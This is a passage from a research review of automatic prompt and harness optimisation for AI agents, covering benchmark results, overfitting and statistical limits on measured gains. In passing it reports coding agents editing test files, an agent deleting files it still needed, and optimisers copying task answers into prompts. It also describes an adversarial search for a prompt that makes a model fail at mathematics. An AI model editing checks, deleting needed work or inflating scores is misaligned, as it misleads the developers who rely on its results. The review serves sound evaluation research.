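The methods also learned from different information. GRPO saw only scores, while GEPA's feedback on HotPotQA named the articles that the system still had to find. MIPROv2 doesn't use such feedback either, although it had nearly the same rollout budget as GEPA. A closer test of GEPA's search is the comparison with TextGrad, which received the same scores and feedback (though not separately for each prompt) and the same budget. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the test scores were as follows:

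| Benchmark | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | TextGrad | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 38.0 | 58.0 | 62.3 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 47.8 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 48.3 | 47.7 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 78.6 | 83.4 | 85.7 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 61.8 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 58.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

TextGrad gained 6.1 points and GEPA 12.2, so written feedback alone does not account for GEPA's lead. The varied pool of candidates seems to matter. On four of the benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA gained 12.4 points over the starting prompt. When Agrawal and colleagues changed only the choice of parent, always picking the candidate with the best average, the gain fell to 6.1 points. That search found one good strategy early and used the rest of its budget trying to refine it.

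IFBench shows one of the smaller gains in both tables. It is also the only benchmark whose test tasks include types of constraint that are absent from both the search and validation tasks.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, to find a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME while still describing the task correctly. The prompt it found included unrelated remarks about honey and the length of the Nile. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. A prompt can evidently change a score by 66 points with little effect on how well the model does mathematics.

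None of the six benchmarks involves an agent that works through a long task and chooses which tools to use. HotPotQA and HoVer come closest, but the systems tested on them follow a fixed series of lookups.

### Meta-Harness: a coding agent that reads everything

GEPA's proposer model sees three rollouts at a time, but an agent's failure may be easier to understand next to other failures or an earlier version that succeeded. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the proposer a coding agent, which is a language model that can search files, run commands and edit code. The agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, rewrites the whole harness, not just the prompt.

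Every harness tried so far has its own folder, with its code, its scores and the full transcripts of its rollouts. In each round the coding agent looks through these folders and writes one or more new harnesses. A quick check rejects any that don't run. The program tries the others on the search tasks and saves the results in new folders. The coding agent decides which earlier harness to build on and whether to change one line or start again. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds.

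Lee and colleagues estimate that testing one harness can produce 10 million tokens of records, compared with about 8,000 for GEPA and 2,000 for OPRO. No model can read that much at once, so the coding agent searches for what it needs. In a run on Terminal-Bench 2, it opened a median of 82 files per round, with about equal numbers of transcripts and code files.

To find out which records helped, they repeated the search on a text-classification problem with less information:

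| What the coding agent could read | Median harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full transcripts | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Summaries were no better than scores, perhaps because a summary leaves out the details that explain a failure. This suggests that the quality of a written diagnosis depends on the material it is based on. The percentages measure accuracy on the search tasks, so they don't show how well the harnesses do on new examples.

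For the main results, the relation between the search tasks and the reported tasks differs from one field to another:

| | Search tasks | Reported tasks | Comparison | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | Examples from three datasets | Separate test examples from the same datasets | 40.9% | 48.6% |
| Mathematics, average of five models | 250 olympiad problems | 200 other problems | 34.1% | 38.8% |
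| Terminal-Bench 2, Opus 4.6 | All 89 tasks | The same 89 tasks | 74.7% | 76.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Haiku 4.5 | All 89 tasks | The same 89 tasks | 33.7% | 37.6% |

In text classification, the baseline is ACE, a hand-designed harness that builds up notes from experience. The gain over ACE came mainly from predicting criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On a chemistry dataset, accuracy fell from 16% to 14%. The winning harness lists all the labels, shows one relevant example of each, and then puts similar examples with different labels side by side.

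The mathematics harness retrieves solved problems from a collection of more than 500,000 and shows them to the model. The baseline in the table is the model without retrieval. The harness's lead over BM25, a standard keyword search over the same collection, is 1.3 points. Lee and colleagues describe all five models as held out, but they had chosen the harness by its results with one of them, GPT-OSS-20B. The harness also helped the other four, which were actually held out.

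Lee and colleagues used no separate test tasks for Terminal-Bench 2. They argue that a split would have left too few tasks to guide the search, and that other teams also tune their agents on the full benchmark. They treat it as a discovery problem, aiming to find a harness that does well on these particular tasks. The search succeeded by that standard, but the result can't show how the harness would do on other command-line tasks. Its leads over Terminus-KIRA, the hand-built harness it is derived from, are also small. With Opus 4.6, the lead is 1.7 points, or between one and two tasks.

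The search log from this benchmark shows how transcripts can guide a diagnosis. The starting harness scored 64.4% in this run, and the first two candidates scored 58.9% and 57.8%. Each fixed a different bug, but both also used a new prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself. The coding agent concluded that this prompt had led the agent to delete files it still needed. It restored the old prompt and kept the bug fixes, and the resulting candidate scored 63.3%.

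After three more failures, it stopped changing the existing parts and added a new one. Before the model's first step, the harness now looks up which files, programming languages and other software are available and lists them in the prompt. This saves the agent two to four steps of exploration and became the main change in the final harness. Each of these scores is based on only 89 tasks, so a difference of a point or two may be luck. But the explanation about deleted files led to a specific test, and the result fitted the explanation.

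### Handing over the search itself

GEPA has fixed rules for choosing parents and for deciding when to validate. Meta-Harness drops the rule for choosing parents but still tests every working candidate in full. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) removes the fixed loop. Its system, ReASearch, gives an agent a rollout budget and tools for drawing search tasks, running a prompt on any of them, getting a prompt's average validation score, and running Python code to analyse the results. The agent decides what to do next and keeps notes on what has and hasn't worked.

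Li, Liu and colleagues compared it with GEPA on prompts alone. Both methods used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the prompts and made the same number of calls to the target model. The test scores are averages of three runs:

| | Target model | Starting prompt | GEPA | ReASearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 46.0% | 50.7% | 52.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 82.1% | 83.4% |
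| HotPotQA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 63.0% | 65.8% | 67.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5 | 35.6% | 42.2% | 53.3% |

The first three leads are less than two points. The lead on Terminal-Bench, the only real agent benchmark of the four, is 11 points, on 45 tasks that neither optimiser had used. Validating a prompt there takes 66 rollouts (22 tasks with three attempts each), so the budget of 300 rollouts covers only four full validations. An optimiser that can choose which prompts to validate fully, and when, has an obvious advantage. In one run, the validation score dropped after ReASearch made three changes at once. ReASearch went back to the earlier prompt, restored only one of the changes and got its best result, 71.2%.

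ReASearch also doesn't have to return the prompt with the highest validation score. On AIME, it submitted a new prompt that it had never validated, which scored 52.0% on the test problems, compared with 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score. The difference is less than one problem in 30, which is too small to justify skipping validation.

Other researchers have put more structure around the coding agent. *HARNESSFLOW* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search to pick which earlier harness the agent should rewrite next, favouring those with high scores or few previous rewrites. With 15 candidates per benchmark and separate validation and test tasks, it raised the average test score on six benchmarks from 58.6% to 69.5%. Meta-Harness reached 65.5% with the same number of candidates.

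### Transcripts contain answers as well as mistakes

A transcript contains the request, the agent's reasoning and the data that its tools returned. The written feedback often adds part of the correct answer. The proposer model can use this information to write an instruction that addresses a general mistake, such as cutting the cost of meals when the hotel is the problem. It can also copy task-specific details into the prompt, such as the name of the cheapest hotel in San Diego. Both kinds of edit raise the score on the tasks that the proposer model has read.

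GEPA's standard request to the proposer model encourages copying from transcripts, because it calls for all "niche and domain specific factual information" to go into the new instruction in case the agent can't access it later. This makes sense for a customer-service agent, since a refund deadline that appears in one transcript applies to every customer. It is less useful in competition mathematics, where the same problem rarely comes up twice. A GEPA prompt for AIME that Li, Liu and colleagues print includes the answers to particular problems.

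GEPA's first test can't filter out such material because it reruns the same three tasks that the proposer model has just read, so a prompt that contains their answers will pass easily. The validation tasks are different, so a copied answer gives no advantage there but does little harm. If a rewrite adds both a useful rule about budgets and the name of a hotel in San Diego, the rule raises the validation score and the hotel's name stays in the prompt.

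Wang, Li and colleagues noticed in 2023 that error feedback can put details of single examples into a prompt. They relied on PromptAgent's tree search, whose rewards come from separate examples, to steer towards other edits. As a further safeguard, ReASearch shows its agent full transcripts for the search tasks but only an average score for the validation tasks. When Li, Liu and colleagues let the agent read the validation transcripts too, its AIME score fell from 52% to about 50%. The drop is too small to prove much, but the precaution is sound, because validation tasks become search tasks once the proposer model can read them.

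Advice can also fit the search tasks too closely without containing any answers. In one AIME run, ReASearch added several general tips on solving competition problems. Accuracy on the search problems rose from 60% to 66.7%, but the validation score was 50.2%, below the starting prompt's 51.1%. The agent noted that such additions hurt and spent the rest of the run simplifying the prompt.

It could discover this only because it had validation problems to check against. For Terminal-Bench 2, Lee and colleagues had to rely on reading the new harnesses and searching them for text from particular tasks. They argue that overfitting is easier to see in code than in a model's weights. Inspection can find a copied file name or a hard-coded answer, but it can't show whether a sensible-looking rule happens to suit the benchmark's 89 tasks better than others.

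## How much has optimisation improved agents on planning tasks, and when does it fail?

Optimisers have raised some agents' scores by more than 20 points and lowered others by as much as 16. On planning tasks, the early gains were small, and some came from prompts that helped agents meet many more constraints without producing many more usable plans.

### RePrompt and the travel requests

*RePrompt* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2024) is an optimiser designed for agents whose finished work takes a lot of resources to check. It learns from feedback that the agent receives or writes while working, such as its own comments on a draft plan, and never scores candidate prompts.

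RePrompt first has the agent attempt a small batch of tasks and keeps the full interaction histories. A language model reads these histories and identifies the main recurring problem, without task-specific details. A second model proposes several remedies and chooses one that should suit all tasks of this kind and make the agent check whether the problem arises before acting on it. For a budget problem, the agent would estimate the cost of a typical plan before trying to save money. The model then adds the remedy to the prompt as a new step or uses it to make an existing step more concrete. The cycle repeats until the prompt stops changing.

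RePrompt does not change the format rules or worked examples. The researchers also wrote several common remedies into the optimiser's instructions, so some of the advice in the final prompts may have come from them rather than the optimiser.

For TravelPlanner, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo and the benchmark's simplified mode. The agent used Reflexion, a method in which it comments on its failed attempts and tries again. RePrompt went through 10 of the 180 validation requests five times, and the researchers then scored the prompt on all 180:

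| | Original prompt | RePrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for which the agent delivered a plan | 76.7% | 99.4% |
| Commonsense constraints met | 56.4% | 80.0% |
| Travellers' own constraints met | 37.4% | 48.8% |
| Plans that met all the traveller's own constraints | 33.9% | 25.6% |
| Plans that met every constraint | 2.8% | 3.9% |

The agent met far more of the commonsense constraints, but the number of plans that passed rose only from five to seven. One of the two extra plans was for a request used in the search, so only one was for the other 170 requests. The researchers also ran the search with five different numbers of requests, keeping the total amount of searching the same, and scored each resulting prompt on these 180 requests. Ten requests worked best, and three of the other four numbers produced prompts that scored below the original.

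Much of the commonsense gain came from more sensible routes between cities, an issue the agent had noticed only occasionally. With the new prompt, the agent still attached flight numbers to the wrong flights, because its comments had rarely mentioned that mistake.

Meeting Planning asks the model to schedule meetings with as many friends as possible. On 100 of these problems, nine of which were search tasks, RePrompt raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 21 to 26, a difference that could be due to chance.

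The third test gave clearer evidence. The model had to describe actions in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the notation that conventional planning programs read, stating when each action is possible and what it changes. RePrompt optimised the prompt using human experts' corrections in one domain, changing tyres. In a household domain that the search had not used, errors fell from 52 to 23, and faulty actions fell from 19 to 12 out of 22. But RePrompt is meant to limit the kind of human checking that produced these corrections.

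### Blocksworld: advice that stays close to its examples

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested how far good instructions can help a model plan. The prompts were written by hand, so the results concern prompts in general rather than any particular optimiser. The problems were very easy Blocksworld tasks in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given.

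Most of the prompts contained worked examples with the reasoning written out, and they ranged from general to specific. These are the results on 261 problems:

| What the prompt added | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples explaining why each action is allowed | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
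| Examples of a method for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples of a method for single stacks | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

A prompt that gave a method for solving any Blocksworld problem helped a great deal, while general advice about planning hardly helped. The Blocksworld method did nearly as well as the most specific prompts with two of the models and better with Claude, although Stechly and colleagues argue that only the most specific prompts work.

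Their stronger evidence is that accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew. The examples for the single-stack method showed stacks of only two or three blocks, but the same method works for any number. The researchers conclude that the models were matching patterns in the examples and had not learned the procedure. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) similarly reports that models imitate the style of the worked examples but often reach a wrong solution, and that they lose track of where the blocks are.

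An optimiser that searches on small problems could therefore return a prompt that works only on small problems. Apart from DeepSeek-R1, the models in the RePrompt and Blocksworld tests date from 2023 and early 2024, so their low scores are weak evidence about current models, but it still matters whether a prompt gives the model a method or only fits its examples.

### Larger gains on tool-using agents

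Strands Agents' *Introducing Harness Optimizer*, which announces an open-source tool, reports much larger gains from changing the prompt alone. The optimiser sorts rollouts into successes and failures, and a language model looks for what the agent did differently in the successes. By default, the optimiser adds these lessons to the end of the prompt. A second version gives each transcript to a separate sub-agent and combines the findings, so that one common failure doesn't crowd out rarer ones.

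Strands Agents reports that, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target model, the success rate rose from 72.6% to 95.8% on AppWorld. On WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products (Li et al., *PLANET*), it rose from 56.5% to 67.5%. Strands Agents also reports a gain on τ-bench, but the text of the announcement gives no score.

The tool's maker reported these figures without stating how the tasks were divided or how many runs the scores represent. A 23-point rise is too large to be luck on any of AppWorld's official task sets. But if the scored tasks overlapped with those used in the search, some of the gain might not carry over to new tasks.

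The announcement's example lessons are that the agent should read a function's documentation before first calling it and, if a search finds nothing, should broaden the search before giving up. A model can easily do both, so a sentence in the prompt may be enough to make it do them regularly.

### Half the runs made things worse

*Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) compares optimised prompts with a plain, unoptimised one. The researchers ran six methods on four tasks, three times each, with Claude Haiku as the target model and again with Amazon Nova Lite, for 144 runs in all. The tasks include summarising articles and answering requests from real users. They involve no tools and need only one or two model calls each, so they are much shorter than AppWorld tasks.

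With Claude Haiku, 49% of the runs (35 of 72) ended with a prompt that scored below the unoptimised one, about the share expected by chance if optimisation made no difference.

The outcome depended heavily on the task, though. On one of the four, all six methods improved on the unoptimised prompt, by up to 6.8 points. If every run on that task succeeded, then 35 of the 54 runs on the other three tasks, or 65%, lowered the score. The coin flip in the title is therefore an average over these four tasks, and the odds on a particular task can be much better or worse.

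Nova Lite did worse. The averages in this table cover the four tasks, and the last two columns compare each method with the unoptimised prompt:

| Method | Average test score | Largest gain on a task | Largest loss on a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised prompt | 72.3 | | |
| APE | 72.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| OPRO | 72.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| EvoPrompt | 71.4 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Promptbreeder | 72.9 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
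| DSPy-style | 70.9 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| PROSE | 72.0 | none | 0.7 |

Of the 24 combinations of method and task, 14 scored below the unoptimised prompt, 7 scored above it and 3 matched it. The optimiser PROSE favours prompts with steady scores and penalises very bad worst cases, but it was no more reliable than the simpler methods.

According to *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), when Darshan and Divekar (2026) optimised prompts for a judging model against several criteria at once, six of their ten configurations did not improve on the starting prompt. They blamed diluted feedback and instructions that interfered with one another.

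An optimiser can limit the damage by keeping the starting prompt unless a candidate proves better, although this can't improve performance when no better prompt is available. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model improves its own harness by testing each edit on tasks other than those that led to it. The system accepts an edit only if it raises performance without making other results unacceptably worse.

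### Do the prompts of different agents interact?

Optimisers such as MIPROv2 search over combinations of prompts because the best prompt for one agent may depend on the prompt that another agent has. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption by pairing ten prompts for one agent with ten for another, which gives 100 combinations. Across several such grids they made 18,000 evaluations and separated the variation in scores into three parts: the first agent's prompt, the second agent's prompt and the interaction between them. The interaction part is

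$$SS_{A\times B}=n\sum_{i,j}\big(\bar Y_{ij}-\bar Y_{i\cdot}-\bar Y_{\cdot j}+\bar Y\big)^2$$

Here n is the number of questions, and Ȳᵢⱼ is the average score, adjusted for question difficulty, when the first agent has prompt i and the second has prompt j. Ȳᵢ. and Ȳ.ⱼ are the averages for each prompt across all the prompts it is paired with, and Ȳ is the overall average. If a better prompt for finding flights adds five points whichever planning prompt it is paired with, each bracket is zero, and developers can improve the two prompts separately.

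Noise produces some apparent interaction in any real data, so the researchers used an F-test to compare the interaction they measured with the amount expected from noise alone. The ratio was below 1 in every case, with p-values above 0.52, so they found no evidence of interaction.

The result applies to pairs of agents on short tasks. The test also pools 81 comparisons, so it is better at detecting widespread interaction than a single bad pairing, such as one agent writing a table when the other expects plain sentences.

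Results are less consistent for teams with more agents. *MAS-PromptBench* covers nine tasks in reasoning, coding and tool use, with teams of two to ten agents. Its main optimiser is a version of GEPA that revises the agents' prompts one after another, using the team's score and each agent's transcripts. Averaged over team structures, scores rose on seven of the nine tasks, with the largest average gain, 10 points, on the APPS programming problems. Results for individual configurations ranged from a 24-point gain, for agents working in sequence on a function-calling test, to a 16-point loss. GEPA improved single agents on all five tasks in the same comparison.

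Optimisation helped more when each agent had a clear job that could be checked and when the agents exchanged information in a fixed structure. It became harder as teams grew. This fits the idea that changing one agent's prompt can disrupt the next agent's work, but the study didn't measure interaction directly. The prompts in a large team may not be independent, even though those of two agents were.

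### Faults that an instruction can repair

Zhang and colleagues attribute their one clear success to output format. The model could produce the format that the task rewarded but didn't do so by default, so a prompt that asked for it raised the score. They suggest looking for this pattern before paying for a full search. Their check for interaction costs about $80 and only matters for systems with several agents. A separate test of about ten minutes estimates whether better prompts could raise the score. They recommend repeating the checks whenever the model changes, since a new model may use the right format by default.

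The explanation rests mainly on one task out of four, so it needs support from elsewhere. The best support comes from *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents. The optimiser could change the whole harness, including tools and control code, so the sizes of the gains don't apply to prompts alone. It ran for three rounds on every pairing of eight programming languages with three models. Each search used 20 tasks, and the researchers scored the result on 50 others, with three rollouts per task.

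The new harness beat a minimal one in most of the 24 combinations, and it matched or beat mini-SWE-agent, a widely used hand-built harness, in 14. Many of the failures it prevented had little to do with understanding the bug. Some agents edited a test file, which conflicted with the hidden tests and made a correct fix fail. Others submitted code that didn't compile, or never ran the test they were supposed to make pass. Each of these faults has a short remedy, such as "never modify test files".

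The most common faults varied by language. Code that didn't compile accounted for 70% of the detected faults in C++ but less than 10% in Go. This is one reason a harness built for one language can fail in another. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the target model, a harness developed for JavaScript worked well in C++ but did worse than the minimal harness in TypeScript. Its instructions were to run the failing test, which in C++ requires compiling the code first. TypeScript tests can pass without type checking, but the scorer checks types, so the agent submitted code that failed that check.

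Optimisation produced almost no gain in two groups of results. Python didn't improve with any model, and only 5.6% of its rollouts had a procedural mistake the researchers could detect, the lowest rate of the eight languages. GPT-5 Mini gained little in any language, although it was the weakest of the three models with the hand-built harness. It rarely made procedural mistakes and mostly failed to find the faulty code or write a correct fix, which no short rule would help with. The explanation that there were few procedural mistakes to correct fits both groups, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and they ran each search only once.

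An instruction can also cause new faults. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, studied individual edits on 11 question-answering benchmarks. They compared 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from MIPROv2, weighting the pairs so that prompts with and without a given kind of edit had similar starting points. Four associations survived a correction for the large number of comparisons:

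| Edit | Type of task | Difference in accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to monitor its own reasoning | Sequential reasoning | +6.2 points |
| Adding redundant or irrelevant material | Sequential reasoning | −6.0 points |
| Adding reminders such as "make sure to" | Mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Asking for a short or simple answer | Logic | −8.3 points |

A request for brevity may hurt on logic puzzles because it discourages the model from working through the steps. The result for mathematics is less certain because it comes largely from one set of easy word problems, where the difference was 28 points, compared with only 2 on GSM8K. The models also already solved about 97% of the mathematics problems before optimisation. All these results are associations, since optimisers often make several changes at once and may add reminders when a prompt is already doing badly. Still,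 they are a reason to be wary of optimisers that keep adding rules, because the same kind of rule can help on one task and hurt on another.

### Room for improvement, and a model that can use it

An agent's starting score must also leave room for improvement, but room alone doesn't guarantee a gain. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six target models on three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues), MCP-Atlas (using tools on real servers) and SkillsBench (following stored procedures in many fields). The optimiser mostly edited skills, written procedures that the agent can load when needed. On MCP-Atlas it could also edit prompts and memory. The agent attempted each batch of tasks before the optimiser learned from it, so learning from a task couldn't affect the score on that task.

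Each cell shows the starting pass rate, followed by the gain in points:

| Target model | SkillsBench | MCP-Atlas | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0%, +5.8 | 3.6%, +1.0 | 3.6%, +4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.7%, +1.1 | 25.0%, +4.3 | 20.7%, +19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0%, +7.0 | 28.0%, +7.0 | 26.2%, +15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.8%, +15.1 | 42.4%, +3.6 | 66.0%, +2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.4%, +3.5 | 54.0%, +3.2 | 73.2%, +2.8 |
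| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.6%, +5.8 | 61.0%, +3.6 | 74.2%, +2.6 |

Each gain is the best result from three proposer models, so the numbers are somewhat too high. On SWE-bench Verified, the two models in the middle gained most. Lin and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gained little because they already solved most of the tasks they could solve. That is plausible for a score of 74%, but it doesn't explain why Opus gained only 5.8 points on SkillsBench, where it started at 25.6%.

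The weakest model had the most room to improve but often couldn't take advantage of it. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its rollouts. In one case it named the right skill but put the request inside a larger command, which the system didn't recognise. When it did load a skill, it followed the guidance only 14% of the time, according to a judging model, and drifted further from it as the task went on. Opus loaded a skill in 96% of its rollouts and followed the guidance in 76% of those.

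The choice of proposer model mattered much less. Averaged over three target models, the best and worst of seven proposer models differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. The smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, gave the largest average gain on SkillsBench. In one task, Qwen3.5-9B and Opus each wrote a skill that reminded the agent to filter out certain records, and either skill fixed the failure. It may often be easier to find the right advice than to get a weak agent to follow it.

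These studies agree that a short instruction can lead to a large gain when it gets the model to do something it can do but doesn't, such as using a format it knows or running a test it would otherwise skip. The gain is small when the model can't find the bug or was already doing what the instruction describes. The studies agree less about how well the starting score predicts a gain. Gong and Wen found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much room the starting score left for improvement and the effect of later edits. Their data are single edits, many of which an optimiser would discard, so the result doesn't rule out a stronger relation for whole searches. But it is a reason to look at why an agent fails before assuming that a low score can be raised.

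Even when a better prompt exists, the optimiser has to be able to identify it. *p1* (2026) shows that a search works better when the candidates' scores differ clearly. Adding more tasks to a mixed set can bring the candidates' average scores closer together, because a prompt that helps on some tasks may hurt on others. *p1* therefore proposes searching on the few tasks on which the candidates' scores vary most. This makes good prompts easier to tell apart, but with so few tasks a prompt can also score highest by luck.

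## How far can a score rise through selection alone?

An optimiser that tries several candidate prompts and returns the one with the highest score can show a gain even when none of them is better than the starting prompt.

### The best of twenty equal prompts

Suppose an optimiser writes 20 prompts for an agent on Terminal-Bench 2, and none of them makes any difference. With every prompt, the agent would solve 60% of such tasks in the long run. The optimiser runs each prompt once on the 89 tasks. The standard error of each score is

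$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{89}}\approx 0.052$$

or 5.2 percentage points, so scores of 55% and 65% are both unremarkable. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The optimiser therefore returns a prompt that seems to solve about 69.7% of tasks, which is 9.7 points too many. Statisticians call this selection bias or the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the same effect on public leaderboards, where the top model's score tends to be too high because it is the top score.

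The errors are not fully independent, because all 20 prompts face the same tasks. If the 89 tasks are unusually easy, every score goes up, and this doesn't help any one prompt to win. With a correlation r between the errors of any two candidates, the average inflation for N candidates and n tasks is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\;\times\;\sqrt{1-r}\;\times\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_N)\big]$$

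Here p is the true success rate and the Zs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If the agent always solved the same tasks and failed the others, whatever its prompt, r would be 1 and all the scores would be identical. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, r would be 0. At r = 0.5, the best of the 20 prompts scores 6.9 points above its true success rate.

In this table, each cell gives the inflation in points for independent errors, followed by the figure for r = 0.5:

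| Equally good candidates | 24 tasks | 89 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.6 / 8.2 | 6.0 / 4.3 | 2.5 / 1.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 / 13.2 | 9.7 / 6.9 | 4.1 / 2.9 |
| 100 | 25.1 / 17.7 | 13.0 / 9.2 | 5.5 / 3.9 |

The normal approximation slightly overestimates the inflation for the smallest set. For 100 independent candidates on 24 tasks, it gives 25.1 points, while an exact calculation gives 23.7. The number of tasks matters more than the number of candidates. Twenty times as many candidates roughly doubles the inflation, while about twenty times as many tasks cuts it to less than a quarter.

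If the 60 or so harnesses in a Meta-Harness run all had a true success rate of 75%, the highest score on 89 tasks would be seven to eight points too high at r = 0.5. That is several times Lee and colleagues' 1.7-point lead with Opus 4.6, so selection alone could account for the lead.

### When the candidates really differ

Real candidates are not equally good, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much. Let s be the spread (standard deviation) of the candidates' true success rates and e the spread of their independent errors. The share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is then, on average,

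$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

On 89 tasks with r = 0.5, e is 3.7 points. If s is also 3.7 points, the best of 20 candidates looks 9.7 points better than the average one, and half of that gap is real. If s is much smaller, nearly all of the gap is luck.

Hu and Tang measured how much selection inflates a score by having small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model was shown four failures and wrote four new versions. The program kept the best version if it beat the current one on a selection set that stayed the same in every round. The tasks were classifying questions, classifying bank customers' queries and solving GSM8K problems, so none involved an agent. Hu and Tang then scored the final instructions on 600 other questions. With 16 selection questions, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points too high. With 64, which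 is closer to the size of many agent benchmarks, the inflation grew by about 7 points during the search.

GEPA's and MIPROv2's validation scores also exaggerated the gains, by up to 26 and 7 points respectively with 16 validation questions.

Most rewrites in these experiments did harm. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of them improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. Bad rewrites make the winner's curse worse, because a harmful edit is accepted only when chance raises its measured score enough to hide the harm. Suppose an edit lowers the true success rate by one standard error of the measured difference. When it still appears to help, its measured effect is on average 1.53 standard errors too high, so the log records an average gain of about half a standard error for an edit that made the agent worse.

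A larger selection set made the reported scores more accurate. It also led to larger gains on new questions for question classification, but not for GSM8K. Stricter rules for accepting an edit didn't reliably help. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

Even an unbiased score for one winning prompt doesn't measure how well the optimiser would do if it were run again. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem with a method called SIREN, which estimates how well a rule for choosing from a fixed shortlist performs. The shortlist comes from a finished search, and the candidates on it are scored on a pool of tasks that the search didn't use. SIREN repeatedly splits this pool in two, weights the candidates by their scores on one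 part, measures the weighted result on the other and averages over the splits. The method therefore needs fresh tasks, which small agent benchmarks lack.

### What 89 tasks can guarantee

The calculations so far give average inflation. A generalisation bound instead limits how far a score can be from the truth, except with some small probability δ. Suppose a researcher fixes N prompts before seeing any tasks. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says that the chance of one prompt's score being more than ε too high is at most exp(−2ε²n). Adding up this chance for all N prompts shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no score is too high by more than

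$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 89 tasks and δ = 5%, this margin is 13 points for one prompt, 18 for 20 prompts and 21 for 100. With 10,000 tasks, the margin for 20 prompts falls to 1.7 points.

Optimisers don't fix their prompts in advance, so N can't simply be the number of candidates they tried. The bound has to cover every prompt that the optimiser might have written after seeing different results. If b bits are enough to specify any of these prompts, there are at most 2ᵇ of them, and the margin becomes

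$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This version holds for any search method because it covers all possible prompts at once, but it requires much larger margins for longer prompts.

A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15,600 bits to specify, or about 15.6 bits per token. With 89 tasks, the margin is 780 percentage points, which is useless because no score can be more than 100 points too high. A margin of 10 points would need about 540,000 tasks. With 89 tasks, the margin falls below 100 points only for prompts of 16 tokens or fewer, and a margin of 20 points allows a choice among only about 60 prompts. This argument therefore can't rule out overfitting in long prompts, but it doesn't show that they overfit.

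### Tighter bounds from likely prompts

Most sequences of 1,000 tokens are gibberish that no optimiser would write. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a language model as a prior, which assigns a probability to each prompt before the data is seen. Its bound in effect replaces b ln 2 with −ln P(p), where P(p) is the probability the language model gives to prompt p, and has slightly larger constants. As a result, ordinary sentences need a smaller margin than random tokens.

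Tests of the bound used image classifiers that take a short text prompt for each kind of object. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, hand-written prompts gave an error rate of 25.6% on test images. The language-model bound guaranteed an error rate of at most 31.9%, while the bound that treats all token sequences alike guaranteed at most 44.8%. But with only 20 images for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, the language-model bound was 63.4% and the actual error rate was 13.8%.

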